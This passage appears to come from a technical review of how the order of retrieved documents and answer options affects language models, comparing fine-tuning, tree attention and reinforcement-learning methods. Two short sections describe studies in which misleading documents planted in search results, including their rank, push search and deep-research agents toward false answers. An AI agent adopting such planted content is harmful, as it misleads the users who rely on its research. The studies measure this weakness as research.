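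Zhang and colleagues estimate that the clustering cuts the work of labelling answers by a factor of about three, but the model still has to process the prompt in all 120 orders. Running every order would be impractical with ten documents, so longer lists would require sampling the orders.

### More accurate, but hardly more stable than Pos2Distill

Accuracy below is the share of responses that contain the correct answer, averaged over three question-answering datasets and two retrievers. The last two columns give Llama-3-8B's reordering error rate, described above.

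| Method | Accuracy, Llama-3-8B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | Errors, gold first | Errors, gold last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 45.7 | 48.1 | 50.8 | 84.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.1 | 41.2 | 47.2 | 82.6 |
| Pos2Distill | 47.3 | 48.5 | 29.5 | 73.2 |
| Stable-RAG | 52.3 | 50.3 | 28.3 | 73.0 |

Stable-RAG beats Pos2Distill by 5.0 points of accuracy on Llama and 1.8 on Qwen, but their error rates under reordering differ by about a point or less. Most of the accuracy gain must therefore come from something else. Zhang and colleagues also trained Llama with standard DPO, which trains the model to favour the correct answer over sampled wrong ones and ignores disagreement between orders. The resulting model averages 50.3 per cent accuracy, achieving about 70 per cent of Stable-RAG's gain over ordinary RAG. On HotpotQA with one of the retrievers, standard DPO did slightly better than Stable-RAG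 (30.4 against 29.5).

The most useful training data were the questions that the model answers correctly in only some orders of the retrieved documents. With one retriever, Stable-RAG averaged 53.0 per cent. Training without those questions lowered the average to 42.5, below ordinary RAG's 45.1, while training on them alone gave 52.0. The model can already answer these questions when the order is favourable, which may make them easier to learn from than questions it always gets wrong.

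### The retriever's order against a shuffle

The accuracy a model loses when the same documents are shuffled measures the order's value more directly. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B lost 5.7 points on Natural Questions, 2.3 on TriviaQA and 4.8 on HotpotQA. Pos2Distill lost between 0.6 and 1.0 points, and Stable-RAG between 0.3 and 1.4. There is no figure for the model without fine-tuning. The retriever and the documents were the same in each case, so the value of an order depends on the model. Stable-RAG with shuffled documents still scored higher on all three datasets than any of the six rival methods did with documents in the retriever's order.

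Chu and colleagues tested the best-case order as a baseline for DGAO, their reinforcement-learning method. They gave a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B five documents and placed the only relevant one first or last by hand.

| Dataset | Random order | Gold document first | Gold document last |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 73.73 | 75.21 (+1.48) | 74.99 (+1.26) |
| SearchQA | 58.72 | 62.49 (+3.77) | 62.24 (+3.52) |

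A working system can't do this, because it doesn't know which document is relevant. The gains are an estimate of the most a perfect ranking could add for this model. A real retriever should add less, because it sometimes ranks the gold document third.

The model does almost equally well with the gold document first or last, which suggests that it doesn't take first place as a sign of relevance. The order helps by putting the gold document where the model reads it more easily, so a model that reads every position equally well can lose this benefit without harm. The estimate doesn't extend to a model trained with the gold document always in the same place, which could learn to rely on that position and might gain much more from the order.

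### Misleading documents also rank high

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, measured how often retrievers rank distracting passages near the top. They gave a model a question with one irrelevant passage and told it to decline if the passage didn't contain the answer. The passage's "distracting effect" is the probability that the model answers anyway. With BGE, a retriever that compares meanings rather than keywords, 63 per cent of questions had at least one passage in the top ten with an effect above 0.8. Adding a reranker improved retrieval but raised this share to 66 per cent. With BM25, a keyword method, it was 51 per cent.

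Strong distractors do more damage in favoured positions. When Qwen-2.5-7B read one relevant passage among four weak distractors, its accuracy ranged from 79.0 to 82.7 per cent, depending on the relevant passage's position. One strong distractor in third place lowered accuracy by about six points on average, and by more in last place, which the model favours. An order that moves the relevant passage into a favoured position tends to move the strong distractor into one too.

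With the five passages that BGE and the reranker actually returned, the order made little difference to accuracy:

| Model | Retriever's order | Reversed | Shuffled | Top passages in the model's favoured positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 |

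The retriever's order has the lowest or joint-lowest score in every row, although none of the differences from shuffling is statistically significant. These similar averages are consistent with the high error rates that Zhang and colleagues found, since a new order can correct some answers and spoil as many others. The models could also answer many of the questions without documents. Llama-3.3-70B answered 92 per cent of the TriviaQA questions correctly this way, which leaves little room for document order to affect its score.

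Ranking documents by relevance may also be a poor guide to which ones help the model. *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* reports only a small positive correlation between the relevance of the retrieved documents and how much they improve the answer. The correlation weakens as the number of documents grows.

### Rerankers disagree about the best input order

In an appendix, Frohmann and colleagues report that their untrained scorer ranked search results better when they started in random order than in BM25's order. Its nDCG@10 was 0.415 with random order, 0.370 with BM25's order and 0.347 with BM25's order reversed. BM25's order puts the strongest candidates together in one of the scorer's five prompts. Reversing the list keeps the same groups, so the 0.023 difference between BM25's order and its reverse reflects the order within each prompt. Dealing the candidates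 out one at a time across the five prompts raised the score to 0.422. BM25's order therefore helped a little within each prompt, but grouping the candidates by rank did more harm.

Other rerankers give conflicting results. *ResRank* (2026) describes a trained reranker that does best with BM25's order and worst with that order reversed, which lowers its score by over six points on a set of search collections. Random order falls in between. The reranker in *Glance* (2026) scored lowest with BM25's order out of five orders tested on 100 scientific queries, at 0.678 compared with 0.693 for the best order. That gap could be due to chance, but together the three studies give no reason to assume that a search engine's order is the best.

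### When rank decides what gets read

In all of these tests, the model receives the text of every document, whereas a search agent gets a page of short snippets and chooses what to open. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built fictional worlds with known answers and gave agents a results page with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral. They then swapped the positions of the supporting and misleading documents. Putting the misleading document first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 points in nine of ten recent models, including 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, they detected an effect in only one model.

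For some models, order mattered mainly because it affected which documents they opened. With the misleading document first, Opus 5 never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened the correct document, but gave it in 43 per cent of the other 142. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66 per cent of trials even after opening the correct document. The full-evidence prompts also removed the snippets and the need to open documents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order. It does suggest that a consistency penalty on answers to a fixed prompt would miss part of the problem in agents, because it doesn't train how they choose which documents to open.

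Rank had little effect in *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), which planted misleading items in the search results of agents that carry out longer investigations. The agents adopted the false conclusion 66.2 per cent of the time when the items were at the front of the results and 64.5 per cent when they were at the back. Xiao and Yu's agents had only three tool calls, and that limit may make the first result matter more.

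### Orders that are part of the meaning

The order of passages sometimes matters to what a text means. When a retriever splits a long document into chunks and sorts them by similarity to the question, it breaks up the original sequence. *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models* (2024) proposed putting the retrieved chunks back in document order. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, compared the two orders on the same retrieved chunks, using GPT-4o and 229 multiple-choice questions about very long documents.

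| Retrieved text, in tokens | Sorted by similarity | Document order |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| 5,000 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| 10,000 | 86.0 | 90.0 |
| 30,000 | 87.8 | 93.1 |

The gain of 5.3 points at 30,000 tokens is larger than any Chu and colleagues got from perfect placement, though the tasks and models differ. There is no gain at 1,500 tokens, which is only about 15 chunks. Laitenberger and colleagues did not test a random order, so their results don't show whether sorting by similarity is better than no order at all. These results imply that consistency training should shuffle whole documents and keep the chunks of each one in sequence.

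Word order is the clearest case of an order with meaning, since "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words. Yet many models based on BERT, an earlier type of language model, kept their answers when researchers shuffled the words. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) cut 967 sentences into three-word pieces and shuffled the pieces. A BERT classifier trained to judge grammar accepted 185 of the results. They then trained models on the normal examples plus an equal number of shuffled ones labelled "invalid". On most tasks, these models flagged at least 92 per cent of shuffled inputs and at most about 3 per cent of normal ones. A consistency penalty across word orders would instead train the model to treat normal and shuffled inputs alike.

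The method partly failed on SWAG, a test in which a model chooses how a scene continues. Shuffling the opening sentence still had little effect on the answers, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues found that a model could pick the right ending for 60 per cent of the questions without seeing that sentence. Answers can therefore stay the same after a shuffle because the model doesn't use the text, even if the text's order is meaningful.

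### Testing whether an order is informative

A developer can test a particular retriever and model on a set of labelled questions, after removing those the model answers correctly without any documents.

1. **Count the ranks.** Record how often the gold document comes first, and how often a strongly misleading one does. If the shares are similar, first place is weak evidence. For the gold document, the break-even shares for RoToR and Pos2Distill, between 36 and 73 per cent, are a rough yardstick.
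2. **Reorder the documents.** Compare accuracy in the retriever's order, in reverse and in several random orders, and count the changed answers as well. Suppose reordering makes 20 per cent of n questions switch between right and wrong. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √(0.20/n), or 2 points for 500 questions. Getting it down to half a point takes 8,000 questions, so a small test can easily miss a gain of one or two points.
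3. **Place the gold document by hand.** Equal gains from first and last place point to a position preference. A gain only from first place could also come from such a preference, so it doesn't prove that the model trusts the ranking.
4. **Check what rank adds to the text.** Fit a simple model that predicts whether a document contains the answer from a relevance score based only on its text, then add the retriever's rank as a second input. If predictions on new questions don't improve, the ranking probably has little to offer beyond the text.
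5. **Train both ways.** Fine-tune one copy of the model on the retriever's order and another on shuffled documents, with the same number of passes, and test both in the retriever's order. This shows whether the model can learn to use the ranking, which tests on an existing model can't. If the shuffled copy does worse, repeat its training with the retrieval scores written next to the documents, which may close the gap.

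## Answer options: shuffled training compared with order-invariant designs

The order of answer options rarely carries information, so a model can usually ignore it with little loss. This makes exact order invariance a reasonable goal, which a change to the model's attention can guarantee but a consistency penalty can't. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues compared eight ways of reducing order sensitivity in decision models. Permutation augmentation barely reduced the sensitivity, while changing the attention eliminated it without lowering average accuracy. They did not test a consistency penalty.

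### Ten decision models under reordering

Decision models answer in one pass without writing any text, so developers use them for quick choices inside larger systems, such as which tool an agent should call next. Liu and colleagues tested eight open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters and two commercial services, TypeSafe AI's Jev and OpenAI's Decisions API.

On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard knowledge questions with up to ten options, the models kept between 35.8 and 86.5 per cent of their average accuracy in the worst case. Larger models tended to be only slightly more robust. The 27-billion-parameter Mammoth lost 10.4 points, compared with 13.3 for the 2.2-billion-parameter d3-nano.

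Accuracy dropped much further in the worst case when the list of options was long. In CLINC150, the task is to identify which of 151 categories a user's request belongs to. With four of those categories as options, the OpenAI API's worst-case accuracy was 97.8 per cent of its average accuracy. With all 151, its worst-case accuracy was 37.8 per cent, which is 44.2 per cent of its 85.6 per cent average.

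Part of that fall comes from the measure itself. The number of orders tested equals the number of options, so a question with 151 options counts as correct only if the model gets it right in all 151 orders. The pairwise flip rate doesn't rise just because there are more orders to try. For the same API it was 13.5 per cent on the full CLINC150 and 37.9 per cent on MMLU-Pro, so by this measure answers were less stable on the shorter lists. The flip rate is the better guide for a system that asks each question once in an arbitrary order, but worst-case accuracy matters more if someone else can choose the order.

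Errors also add up when one decision leads to the next. On Mind2Web, where a model completes tasks on websites step by step, Mammoth kept 88.8 per cent of its average success rate at the first step and 53.8 per cent by the fifth. That is close to the 55 per cent expected if each of the five steps independently kept 88.8 per cent (0.888⁵ ≈ 0.55).

### Eight methods on one base model

For the controlled comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on 891,107 questions from 48 public datasets. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that scores options. The new layer compares the representation of a read-out token at the end of the prompt with the representation at the end of each option, and turns the similarities into probabilities.

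Two of the eight methods adjust the output probabilities for each position, using one correction for all questions. Three average the answers over random orders, rotations of the list, or rotations of a shortlist that the model makes by scoring each option alone. Another, separate encoding, processes the question and each option in isolation and then compares the results. The remaining two are permutation augmentation and tree attention.

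The table shows averages over seven datasets and three training runs. The gap is average accuracy minus worst-case accuracy, in points. Out-of-domain accuracy covers the three datasets not used in training. The table omits averaging over full rotations because running it on the longest lists required too much compute.

| Method | Average accuracy | Gap | Out-of-domain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
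| Baseline | 67.9 | 10.4 | 59.5 |
| Position prior removed (PriDe) | 67.9 | 12.5 | 59.6 |
| Temperature for each position | 68.0 | 10.4 | 59.6 |
| Augmentation, 2 epochs | 68.6 | 9.8 | 58.7 |
| Augmentation, 4 epochs | 67.7 | 9.5 | 57.1 |
| Fixed order, 4 epochs (control) | 67.1 | 14.2 | 56.9 |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 | 60.5 |
| Shortlist, then rotations | 68.5 | 0.0 | 60.3 |
| Separate encoding | 60.5 | 0.0 | 48.8 |
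| Tree attention, no retraining | 66.8 | 0.0 | 58.6 |
| Tree attention, trained | 67.9 | 0.0 | 59.0 |

The position corrections failed because they can only remove a preference that holds across all questions. An earlier experiment shows that such a preference is not the main problem. In *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, Zong, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama2-7B on four-option questions from MMLU. It answered 27.3 per cent of them correctly in every rotation of the options, but only 6.2 per cent in every possible order. Rotation already puts the correct answer in each position, so the further drop to 6.2 per cent must come from how the wrong answers are arranged around it.

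Averaging works but requires more computation. Averaging over eight random orders takes eight passes per question, and the shortlist method used 14 to 32 times as many tokens as the baseline.

### What the fixed-order control shows

The baseline trains for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data. Augmentation trains for two or four epochs, with each question's options in a new order in each epoch. The gap narrows from 10.4 points to 9.8 with two epochs and 9.5 with four, while out-of-domain accuracy falls from 59.5 per cent to 58.7 and 57.1 per cent respectively.

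This comparison changes two things at once, because training on more orders also repeats the same questions. The control isolates the effect of repetition by keeping the options in the same order for all four training epochs. Its gap widens to 14.2 points and its out-of-domain accuracy drops to 56.9 per cent. Liu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the details of the repeated questions, which may cancel most of the benefit of the new orders.

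With four epochs in both cases, shuffling narrowed the gap by a third, from 14.2 points to 9.5, and left out-of-domain accuracy almost unchanged, so the repetition seems to cause the harm. Even with shuffling, worst-case accuracy after four epochs was only slightly higher than the baseline's, at 58.2 per cent compared with 57.5, and the baseline needed a quarter of the training.

Augmentation looked far more effective when Zong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B on school science questions from ARC-Challenge. Worst-case accuracy was 8.0 per cent before training, 15.0 after ordinary fine-tuning and 47.7 after fine-tuning on reordered options. On medical questions, the figures were 1.6, 14.4 and 26.1.

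The two results are less contradictory than they look because the experiments differed in how much training the models received. Liu and colleagues had shuffled every question's options once before any training, so their baseline was already trained on hundreds of thousands of questions in random orders. Augmentation only added more orders of the same questions. Zong and colleagues started from a model without that training, and they report no ordinary fine-tuning run with as many passes as the augmented run. On ARC-Challenge with the options in their original order, accuracy was also higher after fine-tuning on reordered options than after ordinary fine-tuning (67.6 per cent against 51.4), so some of the gain may come from extra training.

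None of this measures a consistency penalty, so the weak result for augmentation doesn't show that a penalty would also be weak. Liu and colleagues describe the penalties of Frohmann and colleagues and of Xiang and colleagues as stronger variants of augmentation, but leave them out of the comparison. Augmentation helped the scorers much more in the OC-SFT experiments, where the squared-error loss already penalises disagreement between orders. Reinforcement-learning methods such as PA-GRPO don't suit decision models, because they train on text that the model writes.

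### How tree attention works

Tree attention changes which tokens can attend to one another and how the model numbers their positions:

1. The model reads the question in the usual way, with each token attending to the tokens before it.
2. Every option starts at the same position number, directly after the question.
3. A token in an option attends to the question and to the earlier tokens of its own option. It can't attend to any other option.
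4. The read-out token comes after the end of the longest option and attends to the question and all the options.
5. The scoring layer compares the read-out token with the end of each option, as in the baseline.

Suppose the question has 100 tokens and the three options have 3, 5 and 2. An ordinary model gives the options positions 101–103, 104–108 and 109–110. Tree attention gives them positions 101–103, 101–105 and 101–102, and puts the read-out token at 106. If the third option moves to the front of the list, its tokens keep their positions and attend to the same text, so its representation doesn't change. The read-out token takes a weighted average over all the options, which doesn't depend on their order.

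The trained version has the same average accuracy as the baseline, 67.9 per cent. Its worst-case accuracy is also 67.9 per cent, 10.4 points higher than the baseline's. Its out-of-domain accuracy is half a point lower, which is not a statistically significant difference. Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic can still change an answer when two options are almost tied, but this happened for at most 0.06 per cent of pairs of orders on any dataset.

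Each training step takes about 1.2 times as long as for the baseline, but the model still needs only one pass in use. The median response time was nearly the same on short questions (38.7 milliseconds against 35.5) but longer on long documents (598 milliseconds against 413). Models that don't use a standard attention mask, such as those with linear attention, need their own version of the method.

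### What the separated options lose

In an ordinary model, later options can attend to earlier ones, so the representation of "40 metres" might reflect that "30 metres" came before it. Under tree attention, only the read-out token attends to all the options. Every option's score depends on this token, so the options can still influence one another's probabilities, but no option's representation can reflect the other options.

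Tree attention did about as well as the baseline on questions that ask for the largest or best option, where it might be expected to do worse. Liu and colleagues grouped 1,035 questions with words such as "most", "best" or "first", and tree attention answered 67.6 per cent of them correctly, compared with 66.5 per cent for the baseline. On negated questions ("which of these is not ..."), the figures were 68.1 and 68.0 per cent.

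With separate encoding, which also hides the question from the options, the model answered only 44.4 per cent of the negated questions correctly. For example, when asked which option is not an electromagnetic wave, it chose X-rays instead of sound. For questions like these, encoding each option with the question matters far more than encoding it with the other options. This may not hold for longer items that help to explain one another, such as the passages that OC-SFT scored better together than one at a time.

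Like any order-invariant design, tree attention can't use a trusted ordering, such as a list of tools that a search system has sorted from most to least suitable. A penalty with a small λ, or CORD's partial shuffling, can keep some preference for the top of the list. Writing the search system's score into each option's text would also keep that information. Many scales don't require this because their words already give the order, as in "not urgent, soon, blocking".

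### Fine-tuning on prompts without order

Tree attention uses the layout of Set-Based Prompting, a 2024 method that removes the order of chosen parts of a prompt without retraining the model. The unfamiliar format can lower accuracy. In *Order Independence With Finetuning*, Brown and McIlroy (2025) examined whether training on the format would prevent this. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama-2-7B on 12,147 MMLU questions and tested them on commonsense questions and ARC-Challenge.

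The result depended on the loss. The usual loss, which raises the probability of the correct answer's text, made accuracy worse. A margin loss improved it:

loss = max( 0, m − (p − n) )

Here p is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, n is the highest such value among the wrong answers, and m is 1. If p is −1.2 and n is −1.5, the model already scores the correct answer higher, but the loss is still 0.7, so training continues to widen the gap. The usual loss doesn't directly lower the probability of a close wrong answer. The decision models of Liu and colleagues don't need a margin to do this, because their probabilities add up to 1 across the options, so raising one lowers the others.

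After margin training, both models answered more commonsense questions correctly without order information than they had before training with the options in the better of two orders. Fine-tuning with the same loss on ordinary prompts helped less when the test prompts had no order, so training on the order-free format mattered as well as practice with multiple-choice questions. Margin training raised the base model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, only from 12.66 to 12.76. Brown and McIlroy did not compare the method with permutation augmentation.

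They also tried the method on text whose order matters. They split 20-sentence excerpts from company reports into four groups of sentences, removed the order of the groups, and asked a model to summarise each excerpt. The summaries were clearly worse. In the published example, the untuned model covered only the last group and left out what the company does and how its sales had grown. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions didn't help. The groups also couldn't attend to one another, so the missing order may not be the only cause.

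### Distilling an average over all orders

An earlier approach leaves the attention alone and trains a model to imitate one that is exactly invariant. Averaging a model's probabilities over every order of the options gives such a teacher, but four options already need 24 passes. Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, trained small students to reproduce the average in a single pass:

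loss = KL( p̄(y|x) ‖ p_student(y|x, π) )

Here p̄ is the teacher's average prediction over all orders and π is the order given to the student. Every order has the same target, so the loss can be zero only if the student is order-invariant. The method works like permutation augmentation with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct answers, so it needs no labels.

They tested a plain student and an error-correcting one, which also receives a single answer from the original teacher and learns to correct it. The table shows results for students with 330 million parameters on RACE++, a reading test with four options, and on choosing the more coherent of two summaries. The teachers have 7 and 11 billion parameters. Sensitivity is the average distance between the probabilities for two orders, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

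| Model | RACE++: accuracy | Sensitivity | Summaries: accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.2 | 0.67 | 61.6 | 0.42 |
| Teacher, all orders averaged | 68.3 | 0.00 | 68.9 | 0.00 |
| Plain student | 47.9 | 0.11 | 65.1 | 0.04 |
| Error-correcting student | 68.1 | 0.25 | 66.1 | 0.03 |

On the summaries, the plain student was more accurate and far more stable than its teacher run in a single order. On the reading test, it was too weak to do the task alone. An even smaller student had a sensitivity of only 0.05 on that test, but it scored 26.9 per cent, barely above chance. The error-correcting student nearly matched the averaged teacher, but it needs a call to the large model for each question, and the large model's answer still depends on the order.

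Averaging over all orders also becomes impractical for long lists. A sample of orders can approximate the average, and Liusie and colleagues found that 32 sampled answers per question were enough on RACE++. But no one has shown that this works for lists as long as CLINC150's.

### Shuffling and a parallel layout in Maya a1

Khan and L compared shuffling with an order-invariant layout on the same training data. They started with Laya, a 421-million-parameter decision model that reads text in both directions and puts a marker before each option. Laya's code includes an unused "parallel layout" that works much like tree attention. Khan and L fine-tuned Laya for four epochs on 2,818 examples written by another language model and tested it on 951 questions with 3, 5 or 12 options.

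The last column comes from a separate test in which all 12 options had the same description. It shows the probability of the most favoured position divided by that of the least favoured, so a model that gave every position the same probability would score 1.

| Version | Questions with a changed answer | Average accuracy | Position ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Laya | 25.8% | 69.1% | 4.9 |
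| Fine-tuned, fixed order | 11.4% | 86.6% | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 7.2% | 86.3% | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled, parallel layout | 0.5% | 86.0% | 1.2 |

Most of the first improvement came from fine-tuning on the task, which cut the rate by 14.4 points even without shuffling. Shuffling cut it by another 4.2 points in this run, but the effect varied. The rate was between 7.2 and 9.6 per cent in four shuffled runs and between 8.6 and 13.8 per cent in three unshuffled ones. On average, shuffling lowered the rate by about a quarter, from 11.3 to 8.5 per cent. In the four-epoch comparison by Liu and colleagues, it lowered the pairwise flip rate by a third, from 16.5 to 11.0 per cent. In both studies, the shuffled and unshuffled models were trained for the same number of passes, and the order-invariant layout removed nearly all the order sensitivity that remained after shuffling.

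The test with identical options shows that shuffling during training can leave a preference for certain positions that appears only when the text gives the model no basis for choosing. In that test, the shuffled model had a stronger preference than the unshuffled one. On real 12-option questions, however, the position of the correct answer had no detectable effect on the shuffled model's accuracy.

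All the training and test labels came from one language model. A second model agreed with 94 to 99 per cent of the test labels, but no human checked them.

### A consistency penalty on answer options

Guda, Francis and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs*, did train models with a penalty on answer options, using no correct answers:

loss = Σ ( log p(y|π) − log p̄(y) )² + λ · H

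The sum covers the options and orders, p̄ is an option's average probability over the orders, and H is the entropy of the answers, which is highest when all options are equally likely. The entropy term, weighted here by λ (which is not the weight of the consistency penalty), discourages the model from giving every option the same probability. It rewards confidence whether or not the answer is right, so the model's accuracy depends entirely on its existing knowledge.

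Guda and colleagues report 52 per cent fewer flips between an order and its reverse, and a 20 per cent relative rise in accuracy, averaged over three small models and four datasets. Their detailed results for one of the models, Phi-2, are much weaker. Its flip rate fell from 63.3 to 62.3 per cent on ARC-Challenge and from 93.7 to 92.9 per cent on medical questions. They also report a 76 per cent reduction for Phi-2 when they trained it on ARC-Challenge and tested it on the other datasets, which is hard to reconcile with those small changes. The study is therefore weak evidence for how much a penalty can reduce order sensitivity, and it includes no order-invariant design for comparison.

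### Choosing between exact invariance and a penalty

For ordinary answer options, exact invariance is the better choice if the developer can change the attention mask. If a consistency penalty halved the baseline's gap in the Qwen experiment without changing average accuracy, worst-case accuracy would be 62.7 per cent, still 5.2 points below tree attention. Training on two orders per step would also roughly double the computation, whereas tree attention adds a fifth. Guaranteed invariance helps most with long lists, with chains of decisions, and where someone might deliberately choose an order to change the outcome.

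A tunable penalty makes more sense when the serving software or the model's architecture rules out a custom mask, or when the model has to relate the items to one another as it reads them. It also suits cases where the order is partly useful but the developer can't express it as a score in the text. λ and the choice of which items to shuffle then determine how much of the order the model can still use.

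A developer unsure whether to use tree attention can train one copy of the model with it and one without, then compare their average accuracy on the original lists and on shuffled ones. If the copy without tree attention is more accurate even on shuffled lists, it probably gains from comparing the options as it reads them. If it is more accurate only on the original lists, it is using the order of the options.

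## Reinforcement learning across orders: DGAO and PA-GRPO

The penalties described so far compare a model's outputs over a fixed list of options or along a fixed answer. Outputs are harder to compare when the model writes out its reasoning first, because two correct solutions can share few words. Reinforcement learning avoids this comparison by scoring only the final answer. Two papers from July 2026 use it to train models on several orders of each prompt. Chu and colleagues developed DGAO (Dual Group Advantage Optimization), and Zheng, Yuan and colleagues developed PA-GRPO in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*.

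### More agreement, less accuracy

DGAO was a response to a failure of permutation augmentation. Chu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each prompt included four solved examples. They trained a second copy on eight orders of every prompt. The second copy was slightly more consistent than the first (58.00 per cent against 56.78) but much less accurate (14.36 per cent against 22.85).

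They test each question in eight random orders and use two measures besides accuracy:

- The consistency rate is the share of orders that give the question's most frequent answer, averaged over all questions.
- The overconfidence rate is the share of orders that give its most frequent wrong answer, averaged in the same way. A question with no wrong answers counts as zero.

In one test question, a pet shop has three cages with 10 hamsters each and three with 5 guinea pigs each, and the task is to find the total number of rodents. The augmented model gave the same wrong answer in all eight orders, so its accuracy on this question is 0 and its consistency and overconfidence rates are both 100 per cent. The model trained with DGAO gave the correct answer, 45, in seven of the eight orders. Its accuracy and consistency rate are both 87.5 per cent, and its overconfidence rate is 12.5 per cent.

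The overconfidence rate rises when the model makes more errors and when its errors on each question converge on one answer. Despite its name, it doesn't use the model's confidence. On GSM8K it rose from 37.56 to 46.87 per cent with augmentation, and both causes contributed. The most frequent wrong answer to each question made up 49 per cent of all wrong answers before augmentation and 55 per cent after.

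### Eight times as many training examples

Chu and colleagues suggest that the augmented model gives consistent wrong answers because its training favours consistency. But the augmentation loss does not reward agreement across orders, and a wrong answer raises the loss even if the answer is the same in every order.

The amount of training is a more likely cause. Both copies trained for three epochs in batches of eight, so ordinary fine-tuning took 750 updates and augmentation took 6,000. The augmented model saw each question 24 times instead of three. In an appendix, Chu and colleagues mention overfitting and forgetting earlier skills as explanations. Liu and colleagues' fixed-order control on decision models also supports this explanation, since repeating the questions lowered out-of-domain accuracy with or without shuffling.

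On SQuAD v2, a question-answering dataset, augmentation lowered Llama's accuracy from 73.73 to 58.11 per cent and its consistency rate from 88.98 to 82.62 per cent. These results also count against the idea that augmentation trades accuracy for consistency, since such a trade should have raised consistency. Overfitting could explain both these results and those on GSM8K, where an overtrained model might rely less on the examples in the prompt and repeat the same mistake whatever their order.

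Chu and colleagues did not run a control with eight identical copies of each prompt, which would have distinguished between the two explanations. The rise in consistency on GSM8K is also small enough to be uncertain. Another table in the same study gives 58.99 per cent for the augmented model instead of 58.00.

### Learning from scored answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, here with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes better answers more likely and worse ones less likely. An answer's advantage is how far its score is above or below a baseline, and it determines the direction and strength of that change.

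GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used method, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO also limits how far a single update can change the model and penalises it for drifting from a reference copy.

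### DGAO's two advantages

DGAO forms each group from different orders of one question, with one answer per order. Let R be the reward for an answer, R_group the average reward over all orders of its question, and b the average over all questions in the batch. DGAO calculates two advantages and mixes them:

- within the group: A_ind = R − R_group
- between groups: A_group = R_group − b
- mixture: A = α · A_group + (1 − α) · A_ind

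Chu and colleagues describe the first as rewarding accuracy and the second as rewarding stability. The weight α is between 0 and 1. DGAO then normalises A by subtracting its batch mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

Suppose a batch has two questions in four orders each. The model answers the first correctly in three orders and the second correctly in one, so R_group is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second, and b is 0.5. A correct answer to the first question has A_ind = 0.25 and A_group = 0.25. A correct answer to the second has A_ind = 0.75 and A_group = −0.25. With α = 0.5, the mixture is 0.25 for both answers. The table gives the final advantages for four values of α.

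| Answer | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First question, correct (3 orders) | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.15 | +1.00 |
| First question, wrong (1 order) | −1.73 | −1.00 | +0.23 | +1.00 |
| Second question, correct (1 order) | +1.73 | +1.00 | −0.23 | −1.00 |
| Second question, wrong (3 orders) | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.15 | −1.00 |

At α = 0.5, the advantages depend only on whether the answer is correct. At 0.8 and above, training encourages the wrong answer to the first question and discourages the correct answer to the second.

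### The group term cancels at the reported setting

The pattern at α = 0.5 is not specific to this example. Substituting the definitions into the mixture and collecting terms gives

A = (1 − α) · R + (2α − 1) · R_group − α · b

Chu and colleagues use α = 0.5 in their main experiments. The factor 2α − 1 is then zero, so R_group drops out and A = (R − b)/2. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the one half, leaving the reward minus the batch mean, in units of the standard deviation.

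At the reported setting of α = 0.5, DGAO gives a correct answer the same credit whether the model was right in all the other orders or in none of them. This result is calculated from the published formulas, and it conflicts with the claim that DGAO rewards stability explicitly. Chu and colleagues criticise ordinary reinforcement learning because its reward depends only on correctness, and the same criticism applies to DGAO at this setting. Consistency can still improve, since a model that is right in every order is also consistent.

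R_group is the model's accuracy on one question over all its orders, so it doesn't measure stability. A question the model answers correctly in half the orders has a higher R_group than one it gets wrong in the same way every time, although the second is perfectly stable.

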